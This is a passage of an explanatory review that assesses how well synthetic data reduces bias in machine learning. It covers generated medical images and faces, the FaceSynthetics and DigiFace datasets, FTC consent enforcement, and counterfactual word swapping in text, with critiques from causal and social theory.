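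Causal generation depends on a correct causal diagram. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas also ran an experiment on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where they had set the causes themselves. When they reversed the arrows in the diagram, the causal method did no better than the worse of the other two. In medicine, the correct diagram is often in dispute. The team assumed that age causes pleural effusion, which is plausible, and left sex unconnected to everything else.

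### Gains with more than one possible cause

Psoriasis often looks greyish or violet on dark skin and salmon pink on light skin. A generator trained mostly on images of light skin could easily depict the disease incorrectly on dark skin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, tried to prevent such errors by having physicians compare pairs of generated images and choose the one that better showed the disease in the patient described. They gave the generator more examples of rare combinations, then trained it to produce images like those the physicians chose. The physicians' judgement is outside information because it can draw on knowledge that is missing from the training images.

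The reported gains in fairness are 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans. Each figure matches the average of four percentage changes in different measures, and a 203% increase in one score raises the skin average. The individual measures are easier to interpret. For skin, the difference between skin tones in how often the classifier gives a diagnosis fell from 18.2 to 4.5, and the difference in how often it detects real cases fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Equal diagnosis rates are an odd goal when a disease is more common on some skin tones. The team started with only about 230 images of dark skin, so the skin results come from few patients.

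It is also unclear how much the generated images contributed. While training the classifier, Li and colleagues gave extra weight to whichever group it was doing worst on. This weighting can itself narrow a gap between groups, but their main comparison doesn't include weighting alone. They also showed an expert 20 pairs each of skin images, X-rays and brain scans, with one real and one generated image per pair, and asked which showed the disease better. The expert preferred the generated image in 85% of the skin pairs, 55% of the X-ray pairs and 25% of the brain-scan pairs. The X-ray result is 11 of 20, about what chance would give.

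In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (PLOS Digital Health, 2026), Rehman, Chen and colleagues generated about 84,000 chest X-rays, 6,000 for each of 14 labels. Adding them to real training images raised one classifier's AUC from 0.818 to 0.841 on CheXpert and from 0.792 to 0.858 on the NIH images, with smaller gains on MIMIC. The classifier scored highest, 0.902, on generated test images, as expected given that it had trained on images from the same generator.

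Rehman and colleagues' main fairness table compares their two classifiers with five built on other designs, so the smaller gaps could be due to the design. A supplementary experiment is more convincing because it keeps the design fixed and raises the generated share of the training images from 0% to 100%. The racial gap then fell from 0.062 to 0.010. But only about 10% of the generated images carry any demographic information. Rehman and colleagues mainly balanced the diseases, so the improvement, like the one in the 2024 X-ray experiment, provides little evidence on whether generating more images of people from a particular group helps.

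### What separates gains from failures

None of these later studies repeats the 2024 experiments with the same data and method. The closest comparison is between X-ray classifiers trained only on generated images. Ktena and colleagues reported a 5.2% gain in AUC at another institution, while Moroianu and colleagues found an average gain of 2.1% over five test sets. The smaller gain suggests that 5.2% was on the high side, though it isn't a failed replication, because the conditions and hospitals were different.

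The successful studies also contain clear failures. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary Stable Diffusion, without the physicians' choices and the other additions. On skin images, it made all four fairness measures worse than they were with no generated images, and on brain scans it made three worse and left the fourth unchanged. On chest X-rays, where the training set was much larger and the imbalance between men and women was moderate, it improved all four. A generator trained on few images of a group produces poor images of it, so a standard generator is most likely to fail for the groups that most need help.

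Gains also tend to be larger at hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data. In the RoentGen-v2 experiments, pretraining raised AUC by 3.3% at the source hospital and by 7.3% on average at the others. The fairness gap barely changed at the source hospital but shrank by 16% on average at the others. This fits the idea that generated images mostly train a classifier not to rely on the peculiarities of one hospital. That benefits patients from small groups too, but the gains are likely to be smaller for a developer who wants to serve a small group better at the source hospital.

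The clearest limit appears in the Oxford team's experiment with sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. In the extreme version, every woman had fluid and no man did. The classifier then scored an AUC of 50.3% on ordinary patients, no better than guessing. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas trained generators on the same X-rays and used them to create images of men with fluid and women without it, but the best of these three sets raised the score to only 51.8%. Because the training data included no men with fluid and no women without it, the generators could not separate the effects of sex on the X-rays from those of disease. When 5% of patients of each sex broke the pattern, the classifier reached 81.8% without generated images and as much as 84.3% with them.

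## Generated faces: balanced numbers and borrowed diversity

Labeled faces are easier to obtain than labeled medical images, which a specialist has to label. A developer can ask an image generator for a picture of a smiling man, and the request itself supplies the label. Faces are therefore convenient for experiments on balancing a dataset, and researchers have tried several ways of deciding which faces to request.

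### Finding and filling the gaps

In *Chameleon*, Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh (2024) start from a coverage threshold, the smallest number of images that any group may have. If the threshold is 100, a group with 40 images has a gap of 60. A group can be broad, such as women, or narrow, such as Black women over 60. Their program fills the gaps as follows:

1. It lists the broadest groups that fall below the threshold, with the gap for each.
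2. It picks the combination of traits that counts towards the most groups on the list. Suppose the dataset is short of 50 images of women and 60 of Black people. A picture of a Black woman counts towards both, so the program picks Black women.
3. It plans enough pictures of that combination to close the smaller gap, here 50, then updates the list and repeats. Ten more pictures of Black people complete the job, for a total of 60 instead of 110. (Finding the smallest possible total is computationally hard, so the program settles for a good approximation.)
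4. For each planned picture, it chooses a real photograph of somebody who differs from the target in one trait. It masks out the person and has DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, fill the hole with the person it needs. Most of the background stays. Over time, the program learns which trait it can change with the best results.
5. It converts the new picture into a list of numbers and checks whether these fall within the region that most of the real photographs occupy. If not, it rejects the picture.
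6. It shows the picture to human raters. Raters call even real photographs unrealistic now and then (14% of the time in one collection), so the program rejects a picture only if it does significantly worse than that. It then replaces the rejected pictures.

Erfanian and colleagues tried this on 756 portraits from a collection called FERET, of which 560 showed white people, 127 Asian, 40 Black, 19 Hispanic and 10 Middle Eastern. The program generated 307 pictures and kept 231, which brought the three smallest groups up to 100 each. The pictures cost $4.91. The team then retrained a neural network that guesses a person's race from a portrait, and tested it on real photographs. They report F1 scores, which combine how many of a group's members the network finds with how often it is right when it names that group (1 is perfect):

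| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Everyone | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The small groups gained a lot, and the overall score fell somewhat. But the collection had only 10 Middle Eastern and 19 Hispanic portraits, so the scores for those groups are probably based on a few test photographs. And because the task was to guess race, the gain doesn't show that any product would serve these groups better.

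Two steps of the program may limit the variety of the faces it adds. Step 2 favours pictures that count towards several groups at once, and in the example above at least 50 of the 60 new Black faces are women. Black men remain scarce unless the developer runs the program again on narrower groups. Step 5 checks each new picture against the existing photographs, and about three-quarters of those in FERET show white people. Faces that are unusual for the collection are more likely to fail this check, and they may be the ones the collection most lacks.

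The raters in step 6 are hard to replace with software. In a separate trial, people rejected 27 of 271 generated pictures. Erfanian and colleagues set three standard image-quality programs to reject 27 as well, and the best program rejected only about six of the same pictures.

### Richer prompts and a partial update

A model can make errors on a group because the training data contain too few of its members or because they contain a misleading correlation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the second problem in *AIM-Fair*, using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained a classifier to detect smiles on 20,000 of these photographs, 90% of which showed smiling women or unsmiling men. It was right 89% of the time overall but only 72% of the time for smiling men, apparently because it had learned to associate male faces with not smiling.

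To correct this, the team generated equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling men and women with Stable Diffusion. A plain request such as "Portrait face photo of a smiling male" tends to produce similar-looking people, so they had GPT-4, a language model, write prompts that also specified facial features, hair, accessories and the angle of the head. They trained classifiers on generated pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. With one plain prompt for each group, the lowest accuracy for any group was 43%. It rose to 70% with 25 detailed prompts and to 79% with 50 that also varied the pose. Zhao and colleagues use "contextual" in a technical sense for these prompts, which describe only what a face looks like.

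The generated pictures are balanced, which is useful, but they also look slightly artificial. A classifier that continues its training on them will absorb both differences from the real training photographs. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing three sets of images: real photographs with the imbalance, generated pictures with the same imbalance, and balanced generated pictures. For each block of the network's parameters, they calculated how strongly training on each set would change it. If the first two sets have different effects on a block, it is sensitive to the artificial look, and if the last two do, it is sensitive to the imbalance. The team then updated only the blocks that ranked low for sensitivity to the artificial look and high for sensitivity to the imbalance. The selection was not very strict, since each ranking in the best version kept about 88% of the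 parameters, leaving at least three-quarters of the network open to change.

| How the classifier learned | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on smiling men |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 89.2% | 71.5% |
| Generated pictures only | 86.0% | 78.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Real, then generated, updating everything | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| Real, then generated, updating selected blocks | 89.0% | 84.2% |

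Most of the improvement for smiling men came from using the balanced pictures last, and updating only selected blocks added 1.5 points. The selection mattered more in a second experiment, where the imbalance was between younger and older people. Updating every block there lowered overall accuracy by more than two points, while updating only the selected ones did not lower it. In a third experiment, where the classifier had to judge whether somebody was young, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 42% to only 55%.

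With medical images, training worked best in the opposite order, with generated images first and real ones last. Here, the team had deliberately chosen misleading real photographs, so training on them last would have taught the classifier the same false pattern again.

### A generator for each group

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found another way around this problem in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*. They first trained a classifier on balanced generated pictures, then froze everything except its last layer and trained that layer on the real photographs. The classifier could then adapt to real images without relearning which features to look for.

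Basu and colleagues also adapted the generator, because standard Stable Diffusion is not tuned to the particular dataset and its pictures may not resemble the photographs in it. They tuned a separate copy on the photographs of each group, such as blond men. One technique for this, DreamBooth, normally tunes a generator on three to five pictures of a single subject, such as a dog. Because a group of people varies far more than a single subject, the team also sorted each group's photographs into clusters of similar-looking ones and tuned a generator on each cluster.

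They tested these methods on two face collections. With CelebA, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. With UTKFace, it had to recognise gender, and girls and adult men were rare. They then repeated the experiment with only one photograph in a thousand coming from the rare groups. The table gives accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst. Group-DRO, in the second row, uses no generated images and instead trains the classifier to improve on whichever group it is doing worst on.

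| Method | CelebA | CelebA, extreme | UTKFace | UTKFace, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group-DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Standard Stable Diffusion | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| One DreamBooth generator per group | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Several DreamBooth generators per group | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

With the original imbalance, Group-DRO beat every generator on both collections, which supports trying to make better use of existing records before generating new ones. With the extreme imbalance, Group-DRO had almost no records from the underrepresented groups to use, and all the generators did far better.

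The team could do so because it had an outside source. It produced the missing blond men with a generator tuned on blond women. The generator had already learned what blond men look like from Stable Diffusion's original training, so this is external augmentation. The generators in the Oxford team's X-ray experiment had no such source, so they could not do the same.

The UTKFace results are less encouraging. With the original imbalance, the worst-served group scored 12 points lower with pictures from standard Stable Diffusion than with ordinary training. The single DreamBooth generator did worse still, and its pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and appearances. In the extreme version, the tuned generators did worse than the standard one, and the team found that many of the pictures were irrelevant or did not resemble the dataset. A shortage of photographs does not fully explain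 this. The smallest group in UTKFace had 103 photographs. In another of the team's tests, on pictures of birds, the DreamBooth generators clearly beat the standard one even though the smallest group had only 56.

### Whitney and Norman's synthetic faces

Many people share traits such as smiling and being blond, so a classifier can learn to detect smiles on men from pictures of fairly few imaginary men. Facial recognition is more demanding because the software must decide whether two photographs show the same person. To do that equally well for every group, it needs to learn how the members of each group differ from one another.

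Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, describe a project in which one of them evaluated facial recognition software. Companies advertise accuracy of 97% or more, usually measured on good photographs, but police may be using blurred security camera footage. The project simulated this by degrading celebrity photographs step by step and checking whether the software could still pick the right person out of a digital line-up of similar faces. The celebrity photographs lacked some kinds of people and conditions, so the evaluator also generated faces with commercial software from Synthesis AI.

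The software let users set age, race, gender, hair and lighting. When the evaluator asked for race to be random, it returned mostly white men and women. It had few or no variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women, although the set looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women. Whitney and Norman don't give the counts. A likely explanation is that "random" meant a random draw from the software's library, in which case the user receives the library's imbalance. Anyone who tested a recognition system on these faces could have declared it accurate for everyone after hardly testing it on some groups.

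*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) also uses synthetic faces to test recognition software, but does so more carefully. It draws on 555,000 human judgements of 10,200 synthetic faces, covering what traits each face appeared to have and which pairs looked like the same person. That is more than 50 judgements per face, so a trustworthy synthetic test set can still require a lot of human work.

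### How 511 people became 100,000 faces

Whitney and Norman's other example is FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 rendered faces from Microsoft. In *Fake it till you make it* (2021), Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues explain how they made it. They took 3D scans of 511 people's heads and described each head by the positions of 7,667 points. From these they worked out the main ways head shapes vary, and fitted a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Each draw from this distribution gives a new head shape.

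Skin was harder to model because generated skin tends to lose its wrinkles and pores. So the team took 200 sets of skin textures directly from the scans, and the program puts one set on each head. It then adds a facial expression, one of 512 hairstyles made by an artist, clothes, and one of 448 backgrounds with matching light.

Wood and colleagues say their model of head shape "captures the diversity of the human population". Whitney and Norman point out that only 30 of the 511 scans used to build it were of Black men. There were even fewer of Black women, and of Hispanic, Arab and Indian men and women. Whitney and Norman conclude that whole racial categories in the set depend on how a program can manipulate fewer than about 30 faces.

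The program chooses shape, skin and hair independently, which is why Wood and colleagues sometimes got feminine faces with beards. It can therefore put a Black man's skin on a head shape drawn from all 511 people together. If the 200 texture sets have the same mix as the scans, about 12 came from Black men, and each set appears on about 500 faces. These faces would combine real skin from about a dozen men with head shapes that may not be typical of Black men.

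Whitney and Norman describe such a dataset as having statistical diversity without representational diversity. They don't define these terms formally, but roughly, a dataset is statistically diverse if it contains many measurably varied records in each category, and representationally diverse if that variation matches how people in each category actually differ. For faces, this includes cultural differences in how people wear their hair or cover their heads. An artist can model hundreds of hairstyles without knowing which groups commonly wear them. Whitney and Norman call the resulting danger diversity-washing, which means using synthetic records to make a dataset look diverse while the criticism it faced remains true.

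### When are 30 scans too few?

Whitney and Norman present this as a risk but do not measure it. Whether 30 scans are too few depends on the model's task.

Wood and colleagues used their rendered faces for two tasks: marking landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and labelling each pixel as skin, nose, hair and so on. Neither task requires telling people apart. On a set of difficult real photographs, a landmark detector trained only on rendered faces had an average error of 4.86% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, compared with 5.77% for one trained on real photographs. They also report that their detectors worked well on MUCT, a collection of real faces varied in age and ethnicity. Thirty scans may well be enough for landmark detection. Measuring the landmark error for Black men separately, on real photographs, would test this directly.

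For recognition, probability gives some reason for doubt. Suppose the 30 men are a random sample, and that some feature of the face occurs in 5% of Black men. The chance that none of the 30 has it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For a feature that occurs in 2%, the chance is about 55%. A developer would need 59 scans for a 95% chance of including at least one man with the more common feature. But missing a few features doesn't necessarily matter, because the software may be able to tell people apart without them.

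A developer could settle the question by keeping the number of generated images fixed, varying the number of Black men's scans behind them (say 10, 20, 30 and 60), and testing each resulting model on photographs of real Black men. If errors keep falling from 30 scans to 60, 30 is too few for that task. If they level off earlier, more scans would not help, and any remaining gap has another cause, such as the hairstyles or the lighting. A simpler check is to scan new people and measure how closely the face model can reproduce each head. If it fits new white faces much better than new Black ones, it has not captured how Black people's faces vary.

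Bae, Hewitt and colleagues ran the most similar experiment in *DigiFace-1M* (2022), using the same 511 scans to train facial recognition. They rendered 1.22 million images of 110,000 imaginary people. In one test, they rendered 1,200 people with 50, 100, 150 or 200 different skin textures. Average accuracy on five standard collections of photographs was 74.8%, 75.4%, 74.9% and 74.9%, respectively. Bae and colleagues conclude that the number of textures matters less than expected, because geometry, hair and lighting already make the faces look different.

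That is a fair reading for the average face, but the test is weak evidence about small groups. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports that 63% to 88% of the photograph pairs in the same five collections show white people. If Black people made up 7% of the pairs, a ten-point drop in accuracy on those pairs would lower the average by only 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied anyway. Bae and colleagues also varied only the skin textures and drew the head shapes from all 511 scans every time.

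### Gaps in recognition trained on synthetic faces

*SDFR* (2024), a competition for recognition systems trained on synthetic faces, found that its baseline models had similar racial bias whether they were trained on real or synthetic faces. Most later measurements also indicate that synthetic faces do not close the gap between racial groups, and some suggest that they widen it.

*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) compares models on two test sets, one of which has equal numbers of people and images from eight groups defined by race and sex. The gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy was considerably larger for models trained on synthetic faces than for one trained on real faces. The model trained on real faces also generally had smaller differences between men and women. The review *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) looks at results on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a test set of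 African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Models did best on Caucasian faces whether they were trained on real or synthetic faces. Those trained on real faces tended to do worst on Asian faces, and those trained on synthetic faces tended to do worst on African faces.

The group that fares worst differs between the two. In the *Vec2Face+* tests, accuracy was highest for Indian people and mostly lowest for Asian people. The test sets contain different photographs, so a developer should not rely on just one to decide which group needs help.

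*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) concerns small, blurred faces like those from a distant camera. Adding synthetic images made recognition more accurate on average. But on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, accuracy was lowest for African faces and highest for Caucasian faces at every resolution reported. The researchers also measured how unevenly false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, fell on the four groups. The unevenness rose at some resolutions and fell at others. False matches can lead police to the wrong person, so better average accuracy does little to help a group that suffers more of them.

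These results don't show that balancing fails, because most of the datasets were not deliberately balanced. *Beyond Real Faces* notes that many synthetic datasets are designed without considering demographic groups. *SynthFaces*, from October 2026, does consider them, and a model trained on it had the lowest ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served racial groups. Its overall accuracy was lower than that of its rivals, which the researchers attribute to an earlier stage of training. This makes the ratio harder to interpret, because it can fall even when recognition gets worse for both groups. For example, if error rates of 2% and 6% rise to 10% and 20%, the ratio falls from 3 to 2. Comparing models with the same overall accuracy would be more informative.

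### Consent as a check on developers

Whitney and Norman's second argument is legal. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does much of the enforcement, using its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Collecting people's data without proper consent, or using it in ways that break a company's own privacy policy, can count as deception. In several settlements, the FTC has made companies delete both the data and the models trained on it. Whitney and Norman's examples include Everalbum, Amazon's Ring and Kurbo, a WeightWatchers product. A fine may be small for a technology company, but losing a model can take away a large part of its business.

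Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as the geometry of a face. IBM released a dataset, Diversity in Faces, made from photographs that were already public, and people sued because it had not asked for their consent. Whitney and Norman read the court's decision in that case, *Vance v. IBM*, as confirming that IBM broke the Illinois law. The case gives developers who want a diverse set of faces a reason to prefer generated ones, which belong to no real person.

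Whitney and Norman worry that regulators will lose a chance to intervene early if developers make that choice. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly flagged people from certain protected groups as likely criminals. The company had trained the system on footage from its shops without customers' consent, so according to Whitney and Norman the FTC could have stepped in before the system harmed anyone. If Rite Aid had used rendered faces instead, there would have been no deceptive collection to investigate, and the FTC would have had to show that the use of the system was unfair. The FTC did take that route against Rite Aid, but the company's conduct was extreme, and because these cases end in settlements, no court has decided how far the FTC's power over unfair uses extends.

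Synthetic data also makes deletion orders harder to carry out. To enforce one, the FTC has to find out which models depend on the improperly collected photographs. If a company used the photographs to train a generator, used the generator to make several datasets, and trained several models on each, the FTC can trace those models only if someone recorded every step. Many companies don't keep such records.

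Bae and colleagues respond that companies and universities have built recognition datasets from millions of photographs of people who never agreed to it, including children whose pictures were on Flickr, while rendered faces need only a few hundred volunteers. Whitney and Norman themselves cite evidence that recognition software gets better at identifying a person once that person's face is in its training data, so staying out of the dataset has a practical benefit.

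Models trained only on rendered faces are moderately less accurate than those trained on real photographs. The best such model from Bae and colleagues averaged 86% on the five standard collections. Adding 120,000 real photographs raised this to 94%, compared with 97% for the best model trained on 5.8 million real photographs. The researchers argue that a developer could reasonably collect 120,000 photographs with consent, though their own experiments used photographs from a collection scraped from the web instead.

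The reply holds for rendered faces but not for all synthetic faces. Bae and colleagues point out that an earlier synthetic dataset, SynFace, came from a generator trained on 70,000 photographs, with the help of another network trained on three million. A smaller concern is that volunteers might agree to one use of their scans but object to another. The Microsoft researchers first used the scans to find landmarks and label parts of the face, and a year later to train facial recognition.

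Bae and colleagues are concerned with the people in the training photographs, while Whitney and Norman are also concerned with the people the system will later be used on. Consent protects the first group directly, but it protects the second only when a harmful product happens to use improperly collected data. A company that paid 100,000 volunteers for their photographs could build the same harmful system, and the FTC would again have no deception to act on. The loss that Whitney and Norman describe is real, but it seems a better argument for regulating how companies use facial recognition than for making them photograph more people.

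Whitney and Norman accept some uses of synthetic faces and think their own evaluation needed them. They want developers to document where every generated record came from, and suggest that the groups concerned could make the synthetic data that represents them. Those groups would then have a say in which hairstyles and head coverings the data includes, and in whether to supply faces for a recognition system at all.

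## Swapping identity words in text

Attribute swapping is easiest in text, where changing a person's group may take only a word or two. Suppose a program predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and most of the software engineers in its training set are men. The developer can add a copy of each sentence with the sex swapped and the occupation label unchanged. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation, because each copy shows what the sentence would have been if the person had belonged to another group.

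*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives an example where the swap works: "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer." A program changes "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father", and the job the model should predict is still "software engineer". Once every sentence appears in a male and a female version, the person's sex no longer helps the model guess the job. The swapped copies add the developer's judgement that sex should not affect the prediction, but no new facts about male or female engineers.

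Swapping makes other sentences false. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a woman who has hot flashes because of menopause. After the swap, the sentence describes a man with menopausal hot flashes, which almost no men have. Sentences about pregnancy have the same problem, and a medical model trained on such copies learns false medical information.

A swap can also produce a plausible sentence that no longer fits its label. For a program that looks for reports of discrimination, "The manager asked her whether she planned to have children" describes a familiar sign of sex discrimination in a job interview. With "him" and "he", the same question may be small talk, but the copy keeps the label "discrimination". Slurs are even harder to swap because no word for straight men carries the same contempt as a slur for gay men. Replacing the slur with "straight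 man" produces a sentence that is still labeled hateful, though few moderators would call it that.

### From word lists to language models

Early programs swapped words using lists of pairs. According to *It's All in the Name* (2019), the researchers who introduced the method in 2018 used 124 pairs, so a dataset containing "the woman cleaned the kitchen" would also get "the man cleaned the kitchen". They also wrote a version that used some grammatical information. It didn't swap words that referred to someone with a proper name, because otherwise "queen" would become "king" in a sentence about Elizabeth. It also distinguished the two uses of "her", so that "her teacher was proud of her" became "his teacher was proud of him". Later versions swapped first names too.

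Word lists cause errors because many words have more than one meaning. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "masters" with "mistresses" and "hosts" with "hostesses". The program replaces a listed word wherever it occurs, so it would change "masters degree" to "mistresses degree".

The developer also has to decide whether to keep the original sentences. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package, offers a two-sided version of swapping that keeps them and a one-sided version that deletes them. If 800 of 1,000 sentences are about men and the rest are about women, the two-sided version gives 1,000 sentences about each sex. The one-sided version, applied to every sentence, reverses the imbalance, giving 800 about women and 200 about men.

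Words for groups other than men and women are harder to swap. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists swaps that went wrong, such as "speak Latina", where a word for a person replaced the name of a language. The suggested correction, "speak Belgian", is grammatical, but Belgian is not a language. Another swap produced "to make someone white", apparently by altering the Dutch idiom "to make someone black", which means to slander them.

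More careful programs avoid such errors partly by swapping less. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) compares a plain word swap for gender, age and religion with one that checks grammar and context. The careful version did better on gender. But when the copies had to stay factually correct, the researchers could swap age or religion in only a limited number of real sentences. One person judged the quality of a random sample of 100 copies.

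The next step was to have a model write the copies. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) describes a purpose-built generator trained on Wikipedia text. Developers can now ask a general language model to rewrite a sentence instead.

### What LGSA tested

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (October 2025) used GPT-4 to write two versions of each sentence for the other gender. The instructions were to preserve the meaning and label, add no facts and avoid stereotypes. Software then rejected versions that were ungrammatical, toxic or too similar to others, or that failed a check on the gender or the label. The design also has people review about 5% of the accepted sentences.

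The developers tried this on sentences from Winogender, a collection about people in various occupations. They trained a simple classifier to decide whether a sentence mentions cash, and compared three training sets:

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With plain word swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
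| With GPT-4's rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

The rewrites gave the best accuracy for women and overall, while the plain swap left the smallest gap. A developer who cared only about the gap would choose the plain swap, though it made the classifier worse for men. The rewrites seem better, because accuracy rose by almost nine points for women and fell by only half a point for men.

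However, this is weak evidence about harder tasks. A program that only searched for the word "cash" would classify nearly everything correctly, and GPT-4 had instructions to keep that word, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting preserves a label that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. The developers tested only gender. They describe fine-tuning BERT, a language model, but the classifier in the experiment was logistic regression on word frequencies.

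The three classifiers may also have been tested on different sentences. If every sentence is about either a man or a woman, the first row of the table implies that about 74% of the test sentences were about men, and the last row implies about 47%, so the two rows can't come from the same test set. One likely explanation is that the developers split each enlarged dataset into training and test portions separately. Some test sentences would then be rewrites of training sentences, which would make the test easier.

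In one of the developers' own examples of good rewriting, an obstetrician tells her patient to avoid heavy lifting in the third trimester. The plain swap makes the patient a man. GPT-4 avoids this error by not making a swap. It keeps the pregnant patient a woman and drops the word that marked the doctor's sex. In another example, bridesmaids help a bride zip up her wedding dress, and GPT-4 has groomsmen help a groom fasten his tie. This reads well, but the tie isn't based on anything in the original. GPT-4 filled in something a groom would typically wear.

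### When the rewriter guesses

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) proved in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that a rewriter can defeat the purpose of the swap by filling in the most likely answer. They call such a rewriter a "context-guessing machine", which may be a language model, a simpler program or a person.

In their example, a model has to predict whether a product review is helpful, which depends on what the review says about the product and not on whether the reviewer liked it. The developer wants the model to ignore the reviewer's opinion, so the attribute to swap is whether the reviewer liked the product, not race or sex. Nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone about products they like and a negative tone about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like.

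Suppose the rewriter gets a positive review and has to write what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. If half of all reviewers like the product, there is a 90% chance that this one is straightforward and likes it. The rewriter assumes so and writes a negative version. But if the reviewer is sarcastic and dislikes the product, the correct rewrite is neutral, and the rewriter never writes that version. After training on the pair, the model treats positive and negative reviews alike, but it may still treat neutral ones differently.

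This example works only if the training data lack neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic person who likes the product writes one, so a rewriter that received a neutral review would guess correctly and write a positive version. That pair would teach the model to treat all three tones alike. For the proof itself, Mouli and colleagues use a numerical case in which the problem remains even with every kind of record in the data:

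X = Z + 2U

The record X equals Z + 2U, where Z is the attribute to be swapped and U is a hidden fact about the person. Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. A record of 1 can come from Z = 1 and U = 0, or from Z = −1 and U = 1. The second case is twice as likely, so the rewriter uses that case, changes Z to 1 and outputs 3. Likewise, it pairs −1 with −3. It never pairs 1 with −1, although these are the records of two people who have U = 0 and differ only in the attribute. One person in five has U = 0, and the trained model may treat those people differently because of Z alone.

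A model is counterfactually invariant if it responds in the same way to a record and to every version of it that could have arisen under another value of the attribute. Training on guessed versions requires the same response only for those versions. Mouli and colleagues prove that this requirement is never stricter than counterfactual invariance and can be weaker. They don't show that such training often falls short of invariance, or falls short by much, and they trained no model to measure this.

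They propose that the rewriter cover all the likely contexts, or draw them at random in proportion to their probability, instead of guessing. For weddings, that would mean including grooms in kilts and sherwanis as well as ties. But this requires knowing what the contexts are and roughly how common each one is, and that information is often missing for a group with few records.

### Can anyone change only the race?

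Mouli and colleagues assume that a correct swap exists and that the rewriter may miss it. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, question whether a correct swap exists, because it may not be possible to change race or sex while leaving everything else the same.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) criticises the usual way of detecting discrimination, which is to ask how an otherwise identical person of another race would have fared. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. A standard causal analysis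 treats sex as separate from choice of department but as an influence on it. The analyst holds department fixed and tests whether sex still affects admission.

This requires what causal theorists call modularity, meaning that someone could change one of these things, or the link between them, without altering the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category is not modular, because part of what it means to be a woman in such a society is that people expect her to study some subjects and not others. They compare this to Catholicism, where belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what the religion is rather than an effect of it. If all Catholics gave up the belief, the word "Catholic" would mean something else.

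They also consider a person who turns down applicants with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If schools and employers had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, turning them down would be discrimination, and the category would then be more than a body part. On this view, the social facts that an analyst tries to hold fixed are what make discrimination wrong.

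Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write about causal models, but swapping words relies on the same assumption. It treats "she" as a label that could be changed to "he" without changing the person's job, history or treatment by others. The Oxford team's X-ray generator avoided a simpler version of this problem by following a diagram of causes, but a diagram doesn't help if sex and its supposed effects are not separate things. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews work in philosophy and social science and similarly concludes that, most often, social categories may not admit this kind of manipulation.

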